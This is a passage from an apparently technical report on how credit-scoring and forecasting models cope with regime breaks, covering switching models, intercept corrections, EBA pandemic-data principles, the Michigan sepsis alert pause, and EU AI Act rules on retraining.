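*A* measures how much the inputs differ in ways this kind of model can detect. *L* is the lowest sum of error rates on old and new cases that any single model of this kind can achieve. In Example B, the default rate of the self-employed rises from 6% to 10% and the mix stays the same, so *A* is 0. The best yes-or-no prediction is that nobody defaults, which is wrong for 2.8% of old borrowers and 3.6% of new ones. *L* is therefore 6.4%, and the guarantee is an error of at most 9.2%. The guarantee holds, but the lender cannot use it because *L* depends on the new default rate. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a way to estimate *L*, but the method requires some new outcomes.

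Ben-David also shows that covariate shift is enough if the old data cover every kind of new case reasonably well and similar cases mostly have similar outcomes. Even then, the required amount of data can be very large. For a method that copies the outcome of the most similar old case, halving one part of the error bound takes 2,048 times as many records when there are ten inputs.

A lender can't test such assumptions without new outcomes, but it can have good reasons for them. The options below differ mainly in what they assume about the new regime.

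### Borrowing from an earlier regime

If a lender has been through a similar regime before, it can reuse those records. A 1989 model by the economist James Hamilton does this automatically. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) sets out a simple version with two regimes, each with its own mean. Nobody observes the regime directly. In each period, the economy either stays in its regime or switches, with fixed probabilities.

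Suppose a lender's quarterly loss rate averages 2% in normal times and 5% in a crisis, with a standard deviation of one percentage point in both. Before this quarter's figure arrives, the model assigns a 10% probability to a crisis, so it forecasts 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 5% = 2.3%. The actual loss rate is 4.5%.

That is half a standard deviation from the crisis mean and 2.5 from the normal one. Under a normal distribution, the relative likelihoods are exp(−0.5²/2) = 0.882 and exp(−2.5²/2) = 0.044. By Bayes's rule, the chance of a crisis is now

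(0.1 × 0.882) / (0.1 × 0.882 + 0.9 × 0.044) ≈ 69%.

If normal times continue with a probability of 0.95 and a crisis with a probability of 0.8, the chance of a crisis next quarter is

0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.05 ≈ 57%,

and the forecast is 0.43 × 2% + 0.57 × 5% ≈ 3.7%.

One figure was enough to move the forecast a long way because the lender already knew what a crisis looks like. If the new regime is unlike any earlier one, that knowledge is misleading. Suppose losses jump to 8% and stay there. The model assigns a probability close to 1 to the old kind of crisis, so it forecasts 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.4%. It will repeat that forecast every quarter until someone re-estimates the model.

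The model is good at recognising regimes. Hamilton reports that GDP grew at an average annual rate of 4.5% in quarters that the official US dating committee classed as expansions, and that another expansion quarter followed 95% of them. The model's estimates from GDP alone, without the committee's dates, were very similar. The model also tracked the committee's recession dates very well in real time, with a delay of one quarter.

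Forecasting is harder. Boot and Pick (2016) cite studies of exchange rates, US output, unemployment and house prices in which switching models did worse than simple benchmarks. *What Causes The Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?* found in simulations that misclassifying future regimes was the main source of error.

If the lender picks one regime each quarter and forecasts its mean, every wrong pick adds 3² = 9 to the expected squared error. Crises take up 20% of quarters in the long run, so a lender that ignored regimes and always forecast the overall mean of 2.6% would have an average squared error of 2.44. Picking a regime gives a larger average error than this if the lender is wrong more than 16% of the time. Even a lender that always knew the current regime would be wrong in 8% of quarters, because regimes change. *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999)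 makes the similar point that exchange-rate forecasts based on the true switching model can still have larger squared errors than a forecast of no change. Weighting the regimes by their probabilities, as in the forecast of 3.7%, limits these errors.

Ang and Bekaert, however, found in *Regime Switches in Interest Rates* that switching models forecast US, German and British interest rates better than models with one regime. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) attributes much of the switching models' poor forecasting record to the choice of test period. Most tests covered mainly the Great Moderation, the calm decades before 2008, and in a symmetric model with three regimes, a linear model forecasts best in the middle regime. If so, switching models may be more useful after a break than their record suggests, provided the new regime resembles an old one.

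### Adding the latest error

A lender with no similar regime in its records can use its latest forecast error to correct the next forecast. Michael Clements and David Hendry studied such "robust" methods, which are meant to recover quickly after a break. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) explains that a shift in the mean does the most harm because every later forecast is wrong in the same direction until someone changes the model. If the only change is in how the inputs' deviations from their averages affect the outcome, the errors grow but still average zero. Such errors are less of a problem for a lender forecasting its total losses than for one scoring individual borrowers.

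Many economic models contain a term that pulls forecasts back towards a long-run level. After that level shifts, the term makes forecasts worse because it keeps pulling them towards the old level.

The simplest device is an intercept correction, which adds a recent forecast error to put the forecast "back on track", in the words of *Seeing into the Future*. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and the mean has shifted by λ standard deviations. Without a correction, this month's error is λ + *e*<sub>t</sub>, where *e*<sub>t</sub> is the noise, so the expected squared error is 1 + λ². Last month's error was λ + *e*<sub>t−1</sub>. Adding it to the forecast leaves an error of

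*e*<sub>t</sub> − *e*<sub>t−1</sub>,

which is zero on average but has a variance of 2. The correction removes the bias and doubles the variance, so it pays only if the break size is above 1.

None of the breaks in Example A is that large. For a break size of 0.5, the correction raises the expected squared error from 1.25 to 2. The lender could wait and add the average of several errors instead. Adding the average of the last four lowers the expected squared error for break sizes above 0.5, and adding the average of the last 16 lowers it for break sizes above 0.25. But by then the lender has enough new data for the window and weighting methods described earlier. Correcting by a single error is mainly useful in the first month or two after a large break.

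Castle and colleagues compare these devices to insurance. The correction adds 1 to the expected squared error in a month without a break, but reduces it by 3 in a month after a break of size 2. A lender that never refits its model should therefore use the correction every month if it expects to spend more than a quarter of its months in the new regime.

The correction can also make forecasts worse. If a large fraud or a recording error raises this month's recorded losses by ten standard deviations, next month's forecast will be about ten standard deviations too high. Castle and colleagues also warn that a correction can exacerbate a break when the model already allows for switching. In the example above, the switching model forecast 2.3% and the outcome was 4.5%, an error of 2.2 points. Adding this error to the next forecast of 3.7% gives 5.9%, which is higher than the mean of either regime.

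Intercept corrections have a mixed record on real data. Forecasters use them routinely, but Castle and colleagues note that many past forecasts failed anyway. Chevillon (2008) compared them with the usual way of forecasting several periods ahead, chaining together one-period forecasts. The usual method held up well only when the shift came towards the end of the sample, and data from the G7 economies supported this. This favours the correction for most breaks, but its advantage is least certain for a lender that has just been through a break.

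### Averaging forecasts

A lender that doesn't know the size of the break can average the old model's forecast with the corrected one, which adds half of the latest error to the old forecast.

| Expected squared error | Old model | Latest error added | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Break size 0.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Break size 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Break size 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.25 |
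| Break size 3 | 10 | 2 | 3.5 |

For break sizes between about 0.6 and 1.7, the average is better than either forecast. Outside that range, it is second best of the three.

In practice, equal weights are hard to beat, even with weights estimated from past performance. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) reviews the explanations. One is that errors in estimating the weights can reduce accuracy by more than better weights would improve it. After a break, the lender's record of past errors also shows which forecast was best in a regime that has ended.

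Qian and colleagues nevertheless warn against recommending the simple average in every case. In one of their examples, one forecast uses the right input and the other is a long-run average. If that input explains 80% of the variation in outcomes, averaging the two doubles the squared error of the good forecast. They also suspect that the simple average looks better in published studies than it should, because researchers usually remove poor forecasts before averaging and say little about the cases where it does badly.

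Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share. Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, show that the professional forecasters in an ECB survey tended to overestimate or underestimate euro-area growth together. Suppose 50 forecasters each have an error variance of 1, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of their average error is then 0.8 + 0.2/50 = 0.804, only about a fifth lower than that of a single forecaster.

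Lee and Seregina separate the common errors from the individual ones and let the weights depend on the regime. This approach beat equal weights on the ECB data, but it accounts only for past breaks, not for breaks during the forecast period.

For a lender, the break itself is likely to cause the error that the forecasts share. If losses rise, ten models fitted to the same old loans will all underestimate them, and so will their average. It is better to combine a few forecasts that would fail for different reasons, such as the old model, a corrected version of it and an expert's estimate.

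### Scenarios and synthetic records

Experts can describe regimes that have never occurred and so are missing from old records. Suppose a lender's experts think the default rate for the self-employed after a break has a 30% chance of being 6% (no change), a 50% chance of being 10%, and a 20% chance of being 15%. The expected rate is then 9.8%. If the self-employed are 20% of borrowers and employees still default at 2%, the expected overall default rate is about 3.6%, with a range of 2.8% to 4.6%.

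The range is probably more trustworthy than the average, because the average depends on scenario probabilities for which experts rarely have a firm basis. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the mildest scenario to the worst raises the estimate for the self-employed by 0.9 points. The ECB survey is a reason not to be much reassured when experts agree on the probabilities.

The lender can update the probabilities as soon as defaults come in, using the same rule as in Hamilton's model. The lender from the discussion of late outcomes, which has about 1,200 self-employed loans less than a year old, should expect 6, 10 or 15 defaults a month under the three scenarios. If it sees 12 in the first month, and defaults are independent, the probabilities change as follows.

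| Default rate of the self-employed | Expected defaults in a month | Probability before | Probability after 12 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6 | 30% | 5% |
| 10% | 10 | 50% | 70% |
| 15% | 15 | 20% | 25% |

The estimate rises from 9.8% to 11.0%. I expect this to be the most practical use of scenarios, with experts supplying the possible regimes and the first outcomes helping to choose between them. It fails if the true regime is not among those supplied. If the true rate were 25%, the lender would become increasingly certain that it was 15%.

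Synthetic records are artificial cases that a program generates from the patterns in real ones, and they are easy to mistake for new evidence. Suppose the lender has 200 old loans to the self-employed, of which 6% defaulted. The 95% interval for their default rate runs from about 2.7% to 9.3%. A generator trained on these loans produces 20,000 synthetic ones, also with a default rate of 6%. If the lender treats them as real, the interval narrows to between 5.7% and 6.3%, although the lender has no new information about defaults and the true rate may now be 10%.

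The proof about the two worlds covers this case, because a generator that uses only the old loans and the new applications is part of the procedure. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) states that transferring knowledge to a new population in this way is generally impossible "without further assumptions", and generating more records doesn't add a justified assumption.

The lender could instead set the generator to a default rate of 10%, and the records would then restate the experts' scenario. Such records are useful for testing how a scorer and the lender's approval rules would behave in that regime, but a provider should document them as a scenario and not count them as observations.

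### Narrowing or suspending use

Sometimes none of these forecasts is good enough to rely on. Quite apart from any legal duty to correct or withdraw a system, the lender can then restrict the model to some applicants or stop using it. (For capital purposes, a bank can also add a margin of conservatism, but that doesn't make decisions about individual applicants any more accurate.)

A scorer restricted to employees, as suggested for Example C, would still cover 80% of borrowers. It is hard to tell which group has changed before the outcomes show it, so the lender has to reason from the cause of the break. A lockdown that closes restaurants, for example, will hurt their owners sooner than it hurts civil servants.

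*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes an automatic version of this decision, called testable learning. A program receives old cases with outcomes and new cases without them, and must either deliver an accurate model or reject the new data. Like the population stability index, such a program can miss a concept shift, so accepting the new data doesn't prove that the model still works.

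A lender that suspends lending loses business and the repayment records that new loans would have produced. Handing the applications to human underwriters is often better. They also learned to judge applicants under the old regime, but they can ask for the last three months of bank statements, which the scoring model may never have used.

Even a few outcomes from the new regime can help. *When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) notes that in image recognition, a handful of labelled examples from the new setting can significantly improve a model when unlabelled ones fail to. A lender can obtain labelled examples by making a limited number of test loans to randomly chosen applicants.

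Take a bank that has never lent to delivery riders and whose experts expect a default rate of about 10%. It earns €400 on a loan that is repaid and loses €5,000 on one that is not, so it breaks even at a default rate of 7.4%. At 10%, 100 test loans would lose

10 × €5,000 − 90 × €400 = €14,000.

If ten of the riders default, the 95% interval for their default rate runs from about 5% to 18%. That rules out very high default rates but doesn't settle whether lending to riders is profitable. The bank can limit its losses by making the loans in batches. For instance, it might stop if at least five of the first 20 borrowers default, which would happen only about 4% of the time if the experts' 10% figure were right.

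## The pandemic: whether data from 2020 and 2021 could be used

In the first weeks after a break, a lender has too few new outcomes. By 2021 European banks had plenty, but they looked too good, because recorded default rates had fallen even though the EU economy shrank by almost 6% in 2020. Banks didn't know whether such records could represent any period other than 2020 and 2021, and in 2022 the EBA had to explain what "representative" meant for them.

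### Why recorded defaults stayed low

A European bank normally records a default when a borrower is 90 days late with a payment, or when the bank concludes that the borrower is unlikely to pay in full. Pandemic support affected both triggers.

Payment holidays, or moratoria, weakened the first trigger because a borrower with no payment due can't be late. Normally they might have set off the second, because a bank that eases the terms for a borrower in difficulty has to check whether this is a distressed restructuring, which counts as a default. In April 2020 the EBA allowed banks not to treat general payment holidays automatically as distressed restructurings. It extended this relief to September 2020 and then, during the second wave, to March 2021. Banks still had to look for borrowers who were unlikely to pay. According to the EBA's closure report on these measures (2022), payment holidays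 covered more than €800 billion of loans at their peak, about 6.5% of all lending to households and companies.

A public guarantee pays the bank after a default, but it can also help prevent defaults indirectly. Guarantees encouraged banks to lend to firms that were running out of cash, and a firm can use a new loan to keep up the payments on an old one. Guaranteed loans grew from €184 billion in mid-2020 to €378 billion in the third quarter of 2021. Banks in France, Italy and Spain made more than 95% of them.

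Under furlough schemes, the state paid part of the wages of employees whose firms had no work for them, so many could keep paying their mortgages. SURE, an EU programme that lent governments money for such schemes, supported about 31.5 million people and 2.5 million firms in 2020, according to IEU Monitoring.

Bankruptcies fell too. According to CDE Almería's *Business registrations and bankruptcies in the EU*, the EU had 24% more of them in the second quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, so the figure for spring 2020 was about a fifth below even the low level of 2021. One reason was that some countries, including Germany, had suspended the duty to file for insolvency.

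Borrowers who had received support later did worse than others. By mid-2022, 6.2% of loans with an expired payment holiday were non-performing (long overdue or unlikely to be paid in full), compared with 1.8% of all loans. Among household loans without a mortgage, the figure was 12%. Borrowers in the deepest trouble were probably the most likely to ask for a holiday, so these figures don't prove that the holidays merely delayed defaults. The non-performing share of guaranteed loans rose from 0.6% to 3.7% in two years, but some rise was inevitable because a new loan can't be 90 days overdue.

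### The EBA's four principles

Banks and supervisors needed to know what to do with these records when they next updated their models. On 21 June 2022, after requests for clarification, the EBA (2022) published four principles. It planned to include them in a handbook on validating models, which came out in August 2023, according to Iason Consulting (2023). The full text is the EBA's *Principles that should be applied in ensuring representativeness of the IRB-relevant data*. (IRB stands for "internal ratings-based", the approach of banks that use their own risk estimates.)

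Under Principle 1, the 2017 guidelines still apply, so banks could not simply leave 2020 and 2021 out of their long-run averages. If those years were unrepresentative, the remedy was an adjustment and a larger margin of conservatism.

Principle 2 covers falls in estimated risk that did not come from a recalibration. Such falls were a concern, and the EBA's *Results from the 2021 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2022) has a section on decreases in average default probabilities at the end of 2020. A bank whose average estimate is significantly lower than at the end of 2019 should find out which inputs caused the fall and whether similar values occur in the data the model is based on.

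Suppose a restaurant's bank balance rises from €10,000 to €60,000 because it has taken out a guaranteed loan. In a model fitted to earlier years, a high balance is associated with good business, so the restaurant's estimated default probability falls. The balance is correct, but its relation to default has changed. This is called concept shift. The bank may have to rebuild the model. In the meantime, it can treat such balances as outliers or missing values, place these borrowers in a riskier grade, or recalibrate the model.

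The bank does not need to do anything if it can show that the borrowers have really become safer. To show this, the relation between the improved inputs and default must hold both with and without the pandemic data. The check without the pandemic data is more informative, because the same support may have both raised account balances and kept defaults low during the pandemic, so the relation may look sound in that data when it isn't.

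Under Principle 3, a bank should postpone any recalibration to a lower long-run average default rate if there are signs that recent rates are unrepresentative. It should wait until it is "sufficiently certain" that the fall in rates will last and does not result from pandemic support. Which signs count depends on the kind of support.

| Support | How it could lower recorded defaults | Default rates of 2020 and 2021 |
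|---|---|---|
| Payment holidays for a significant share of the loans | Nothing was due, and easier terms did not automatically count as a default | Treat as showing signs of being unrepresentative |
| Public guarantees for a significant share of the loans | Firms that were not viable stayed in business | Treat as showing signs of being unrepresentative |
| Other measures that governments had used before | Borrowers kept more of their income | Do not assume that they are unrepresentative |
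| Other temporary measures used for the first time | Borrowers kept more of their income | Possibly unrepresentative, depending on who used the support and how much |

The EBA did not define a "significant share", and even a small share can matter. Suppose 6.5% of a bank's borrowers have a payment holiday, and 10% of them would otherwise have defaulted. If none of them default, the overall default rate is 0.65 percentage points too low, which is a large error for a bank whose default rate is usually 1% or 2%.

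The distinction between old and new support makes sense because the target population includes borrowers in future recessions. If a government subsidises wages in every recession, records from a recession with subsidies are a better guide to the next one than records from one without them. But the relevance of the records depends on whether a measure will return, and new measures can return too. In March 2022, three months before the EBA published its principles, the European Commission adopted another framework for state support to firms, this time because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

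Principle 4 applies the same caution to downturn LGD, the loss given default that a bank expects in bad economic times. A bank should postpone lowering this figure until the pandemic's effect is visible in its losses. The effect takes longer to appear in losses than in defaults, because a bank knows its loss only after it has recovered what it can, for instance by selling a house. If there are signs that losses will be higher, the bank should add a margin without waiting.

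The two estimates are also connected. If a payment holiday delays default only for the weakest borrowers, the default rate falls but each eventual default may cost more. The EBA therefore told banks to compare the reasons for default in the pandemic years with those in normal years, and to consider adjusting both estimates if the reasons differ significantly.

### Two bad years with few defaults

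The bank in Example D has data from eight good years and two bad ones. Its long-run average default rate is 2.0%, because one year in three is typically bad. Suppose it adds data from 2020 and 2021, each with a default rate of 0.8%.

| Treatment of 2020 and 2021 | Average good year | Average bad year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet added | 1% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Counted as good years | 0.96% | 4% | 1.97% |
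| Counted as bad years | 1% | 2.4% | 1.47% |

Counting 2020 and 2021 as bad years is plausible. Output fell sharply in 2020, and Pretorius includes the start of the pandemic in his list of bad periods for Dutch mortgages. The bank would then have four bad years out of twelve, exactly the typical share, and could argue that its history needs no adjustment. Under the EU formula for residential mortgages, its capital requirement would fall by about 18%, before any margin or minimum is applied.

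A bank can have the right number of bad years in its data and still underestimate risk if support hid the defaults in some of them. Principle 3 is best suited to preventing this error. Backcasting has a similar weakness. If a bank includes 2020 when it estimates how defaults respond to GDP, it will find that even a deep recession barely raises defaults, and its reconstructed default rates for earlier recessions will be too low.

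### A heavier burden of proof for lower estimates

The EBA calls a downward revision of the long-run average an "exceptional case". A bank making one must show that payment holidays and guarantees did not cause the fall in defaults, that nothing indicates that other temporary support caused it, and that the new average allows for the increased uncertainty.

Banks that raise their estimates do not have to pass this test. If the default rate in Example D had been 5% in both pandemic years, the long-run average would have risen to about 2.2%. The bank would not have had to rule out lockdowns as the cause, although they were as temporary as the support.

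One argument for this asymmetry is that the missing defaults might only have been delayed. Suppose a bank's default rate is normally 1% a year, and support delays half of the defaults of 2020 and 2021 by two years. The recorded rates for 2020 to 2023 are then 0.5%, 0.5%, 1.5% and 1.5%. If the bank recalibrates at the end of 2021, it uses only the two low figures from this period. If it waits until the end of 2023, the four-year average is 1% and needs no correction.

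The other argument is prudence, because a bank that underestimates risk may discover the mistake only in a recession, when new capital is hard to raise. Supervisors also had reason to distrust falling averages. In its report on the 2022 benchmarking exercise, the EBA (2023) noted a shift in long-run averages towards years with better conditions or fewer defaults. The causes it listed included the addition of the last pre-pandemic data and the possible removal of data from earlier crises.

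One objection to the asymmetry is that it biases estimates upwards, because they can rise more easily than they fall. Suppose new data would change a bank's average by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. If the bank applies every increase and postpones every decrease, its estimate will be about 0.08 percentage points too high on average. Bank rules already provide for prudence separately, through the margin of conservatism. Building prudence into the long-run average as well makes it harder to see how much caution the final figure contains.

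Holding excess capital is also costly. If 1.47% had been the correct average in Example D, a bank that kept using 2.0% would have needed about 21% more capital than the formula requires, and it would probably have passed some of the cost on to borrowers. This burden is hardest to justify for loans that received little support. A bank with such loans can easily show that few of its borrowers had payment holidays, but it would struggle to trace every effect of tax relief and wage subsidies.

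Waiting also helps only if support delayed defaults. If it prevented them, no later wave will bring the average back up, and the bank still has to judge whether governments would provide such support again. The EBA also set no end date. According to BNP Paribas, €444 billion of euro-area loans, 3.1% of the total, still had some form of support at the end of 2021. In mid-2022, 83% of guaranteed loans had a maturity of more than two years, so a bank that waited for the last effects to disappear could have been waiting well after 2024.

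On balance, the asymmetry was reasonable in June 2022, when late defaults were a serious possibility and a short wait would do little harm. A fixed review date would have made it easier to defend.

### What happened to insolvencies afterwards

The EBA had warned that higher default rates might follow the low ones of 2020 and 2021. Business bankruptcies did rise, and by the second quarter of 2025 the EU index was at its highest since 2018, according to Trans.info. Bankruptcies then rose 4.4% in the third quarter (Euronews (2025)) and 2.5% in the fourth (Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus business registrations outpace EU average in late 2025* (2026)). In the second quarter of 2026 they were 5.7% higher than in the first (Eurostat's *Business registrations down, bankruptcies up in Q2 2026* (2026)).

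The increase differed greatly between countries. In the latest figures available in July 2026, from Eurostat's *Business registration and bankruptcy index by NACE Rev.2 activity*, the index stood at 256 in France, 178 in Germany, 138 in Spain and 111 in Italy, with 2021 as 100. A bank that had treated 2021 as a normal year would have been badly wrong about French firms and much less wrong about Italian ones.

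These figures support the EBA's caution about business loans, with some reservations. The starting point was unusually low, the index counts bankrupt firms whether or not they had a bank loan, and it isn't adjusted for growth in the number of firms. It also can't show whether waiting was right for mortgages.

The recent rise in bankruptcies is also weak evidence that the pandemic defaults were merely delayed. A firm kept alive only by support would probably have failed within two or three years of losing it, but bankruptcies were still rising in 2026. Belgium had a record 8,597 in the first nine months of that year. *Why are business bankruptcies breaking records in Belgium?* (Richards, 2026) links them to inflation and rising interest rates. The EBA was right that the low default rates would not last, but later shocks were probably part of the reason.

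Whether the later defaults were delayed or new makes little difference to a long-run average, because the low default rates of 2020 and 2021 were a poor guide to the following years either way. But a bank that wants to know how support affects defaults in a recession still has to tell the two apart.

### Banks' other models

The pandemic also affected models unrelated to capital requirements. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks about their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports that about 35% saw a negative effect on their models' performance. It attributes this to large movements in the economy, such as rising unemployment and mortgage payment relief, which forced banks to recalibrate both machine-learning and traditional models.

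The sample consisted of 26 banks with about 88% of all UK bank assets, according to the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), so 35% means about nine banks. Banks could report a small or a large effect but could not give a figure for it. In August 2020 no bank could yet have a full year of outcomes for loans made in the pandemic, so the answers probably reflect early arrears and models with faster feedback, such as those that detect fraud. The Bank of England concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring because testing a model once was not enough.

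Britain's Bounce Back Loan scheme also produced unusual loan records. The government guaranteed 100% of each loan, and banks lent without assessing whether the business was creditworthy. The records therefore include outcomes for borrowers whom banks would normally have rejected. A bank could use these records to study risky applicants, but it would need to model them separately from its ordinary loans, because the lending standards were different and businesses may have applied for different reasons.

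EU banks had similar trouble with the models that estimate expected credit losses for their accounts. Many of these models link defaults to economic forecasts, and in 2020 the forecasts went far outside the range of past data. Most banks changed their economic scenarios or gave more weight to the pessimistic ones, and many added overlays, manual adjustments to a model's result. The EBA accepted overlays as a temporary solution but criticised some other practices, including the use of pre-pandemic forecasts and changes that reduced the influence of the worst scenario. Banks that used overlays more had set aside more money relative to their loans.

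An overlay is quick and lets a bank use information that its old records lack. But it depends on judgement, and the EBA found that overlays made banks' estimates diverge more. By late 2022 banks were releasing some of the pandemic overlays and adding new ones for the energy crisis and the war in Ukraine.

### The sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020, the University of Michigan Hospital paused alerts from its Epic Sepsis Model after nurses reported too many of them. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. It gives a score from 0 to 100, and staff received an alert when a patient scored 6 or above.

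*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) describes the alerts as spurious. It mentions changes in the patients' demographics, which would be covariate shift, and a fundamental change in the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is concept shift. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial infection before the pandemic, but in a ward full of COVID-19 patients it often had another cause.

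*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), a later and less conclusive count, compared the numbers of patients and alerts three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases.

| Total for 24 hospitals, per day | Three weeks before | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

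Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the patients the hospitals lost would have caused an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have given a rate of only 14%. The cancellations alone therefore can't explain the rise to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day could have been false alarms caused by COVID-19 fevers, or correct warnings about very sick new patients. Wong and colleagues did not test the model's accuracy, so we can't tell which from their figures.

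For the nurses this made little difference at the time, because even correct alerts are useless if nobody can respond to them all. Pausing the alerts was a reasonable emergency measure, but it left staff without automatic warnings for patients who really were developing bacterial sepsis.

Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI and worked on both papers, warned in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that researchers evaluating AI models on data from after the start of the pandemic should interpret their findings in that context. That context matters especially when a hospital decides whether to use a model again. A sepsis model that fails on records from April 2020 may still work well in an ordinary ward, and a model retrained mainly on those records may learn to ignore fevers that matter there.

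## Updating the model and documenting compliance

The Michigan hospital could pause its sepsis alerts at once. Replacing a model takes longer because the provider needs suitable data and may have to assess the new version before releasing it. The provider must also be able to show an authority why it considers those data representative.

### From the first signs to withdrawal

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. A company that sells a credit scorer does not see who repays, so it depends on the banks that use the scorer for this data. Its contracts should require the banks to report repayment outcomes regularly, separately for each important group.

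Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the amendment described earlier, providers still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission will no longer impose a binding template for it. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules start to apply to credit scorers. The amendment did not change the rules on corrective action and modified systems in Articles 20, 3(23) and 43(4).

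Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform the deployers. Withdrawal stops further sales, while a recall also ends use by existing customers. If the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

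In the variant of Example C, the default rate of the self-employed rises by four percentage points after the company sells its scorer. Even if Article 10 applies only at market entry and the old training data therefore still comply, the scorer's resulting error can breach the accuracy requirement in Article 15 and so trigger Article 20.

The Act does not specify how much evidence gives a provider "reason to consider" that something is wrong. Completed outcomes would take about eight months to show this break clearly, while monthly default counts could show it in two. A sensible provider would require stronger evidence for measures that are harder to reverse. Two bad months may be enough to justify switching off the scorer for self-employed applicants, which is easy to undo, but a full recall needs stronger evidence.

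### When retraining needs a new assessment

Retraining is the obvious correction, but it can count as a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4), which the provider of a credit scorer carries out itself.

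Retraining that counts as a substantial modification also ends an older system's grace period, because recital 177 treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, treats routine retraining as a grey area. One example is a recruitment system that a company regularly retrains on the latest 12 months of applications, which may slightly change its performance for different demographic groups. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series, and they have an interest in a narrow definition of substantial modification, but the law is still unclear. The Commission plans to issue guidelines on the term, according to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

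Retraining after a break is less ambiguous than routine retraining. If the company in Example C raises its estimate for the self-employed from 6% to 10%, banks will probably reject more of them. The company would have only a weak argument that the change repairs compliance and so does not "affect" it, because nobody knows whether the repair has worked until someone assesses it.

A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning the change in advance. Article 43(4) expressly allows this only for systems that continue to learn after sale, which Recital 128 describes as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" (in the copy published by the German consultancy DATUREX). A scorer that analysts retrain by hand once a year does not fit this description. However, the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned, so the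 exclusion should also cover planned retraining by hand.

Planning for a break is difficult. Suppose the company's plan allows quarterly retraining as long as no group's estimated default rate moves by more than two percentage points. This allows ordinary updates, but not the four-point rise in Example C. A plan with no limit would allow the rise, but then results that nobody had considered would have been approved in the original assessment.

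A better plan specifies how the company will select new data and which tests the retrained scorer must pass, such as predicting recent defaults in each main group to within a set error. The company can also run this procedure in advance on synthetic records in which 10% of the self-employed default. If it documents how the scorer then behaves, it can reasonably say that it foresaw such a change.

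Even after an unplanned change, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules does not require a manufacturer to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect, as CERRE explains.

An update that is harmless in one system can disrupt another that relies on its output. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set alarm thresholds after surgery. When the provider of the scoring system recalibrates it under an approved plan, the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed. A bank's credit-limit software can have the same problem after an update to the credit-scoring model it uses, so the update plan should list every system that uses the scores.

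A bank that substantially modifies a scorer it has bought becomes the provider of the modified version. The European Union's amendment specifies what the original provider must then give the bank, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. A seller should therefore document its data well enough for another company to continue the work.

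### Capital models and medical devices

Under the rules explained in the ECB's guide, European banks must get outside approval for material changes to their capital models and notify their supervisor of any other changes, either before or after making them. A change is material if, for example, it cuts the model's risk-weighted exposures (loans weighted by risk, which determine the capital requirement) by at least 15%. There is no such threshold for increases, so a bank can often respond faster to a break that raises losses than to one that lowers them. But a change that significantly alters how the model ranks borrowers by risk is material whether it raises or lowers these exposures.

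Approval can be slow. The figures in a bank's application may be up to nine months old, the supervisor then has to review the application, and the bank normally has up to three months to introduce the approved model.

A self-updating model could change substantially without approval if each update is small. The ECB therefore expects banks to block automatic changes that need approval or advance notice, and to monitor whether smaller ones add up to a material change. If each monthly update cuts risk-weighted exposures by 2%, the cumulative reduction passes the 5% threshold for advance notice after three months and the 15% threshold for approval after nine.

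Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make these changes, by hand or automatically, without a new application.

In 2021 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that study participants and data sets should be representative of the intended patients. Its examples of relevant characteristics include age, sex and ethnicity, but not the date of the records. A data set could match today's patients on every listed characteristic and still come entirely from before a pandemic. Another principle, which partly fills this gap, is that manufacturers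 should monitor models in use and manage the risks of retraining, including data drift.

| | Credit scorer under the AI Act | European capital model | US medical device with an approved plan |
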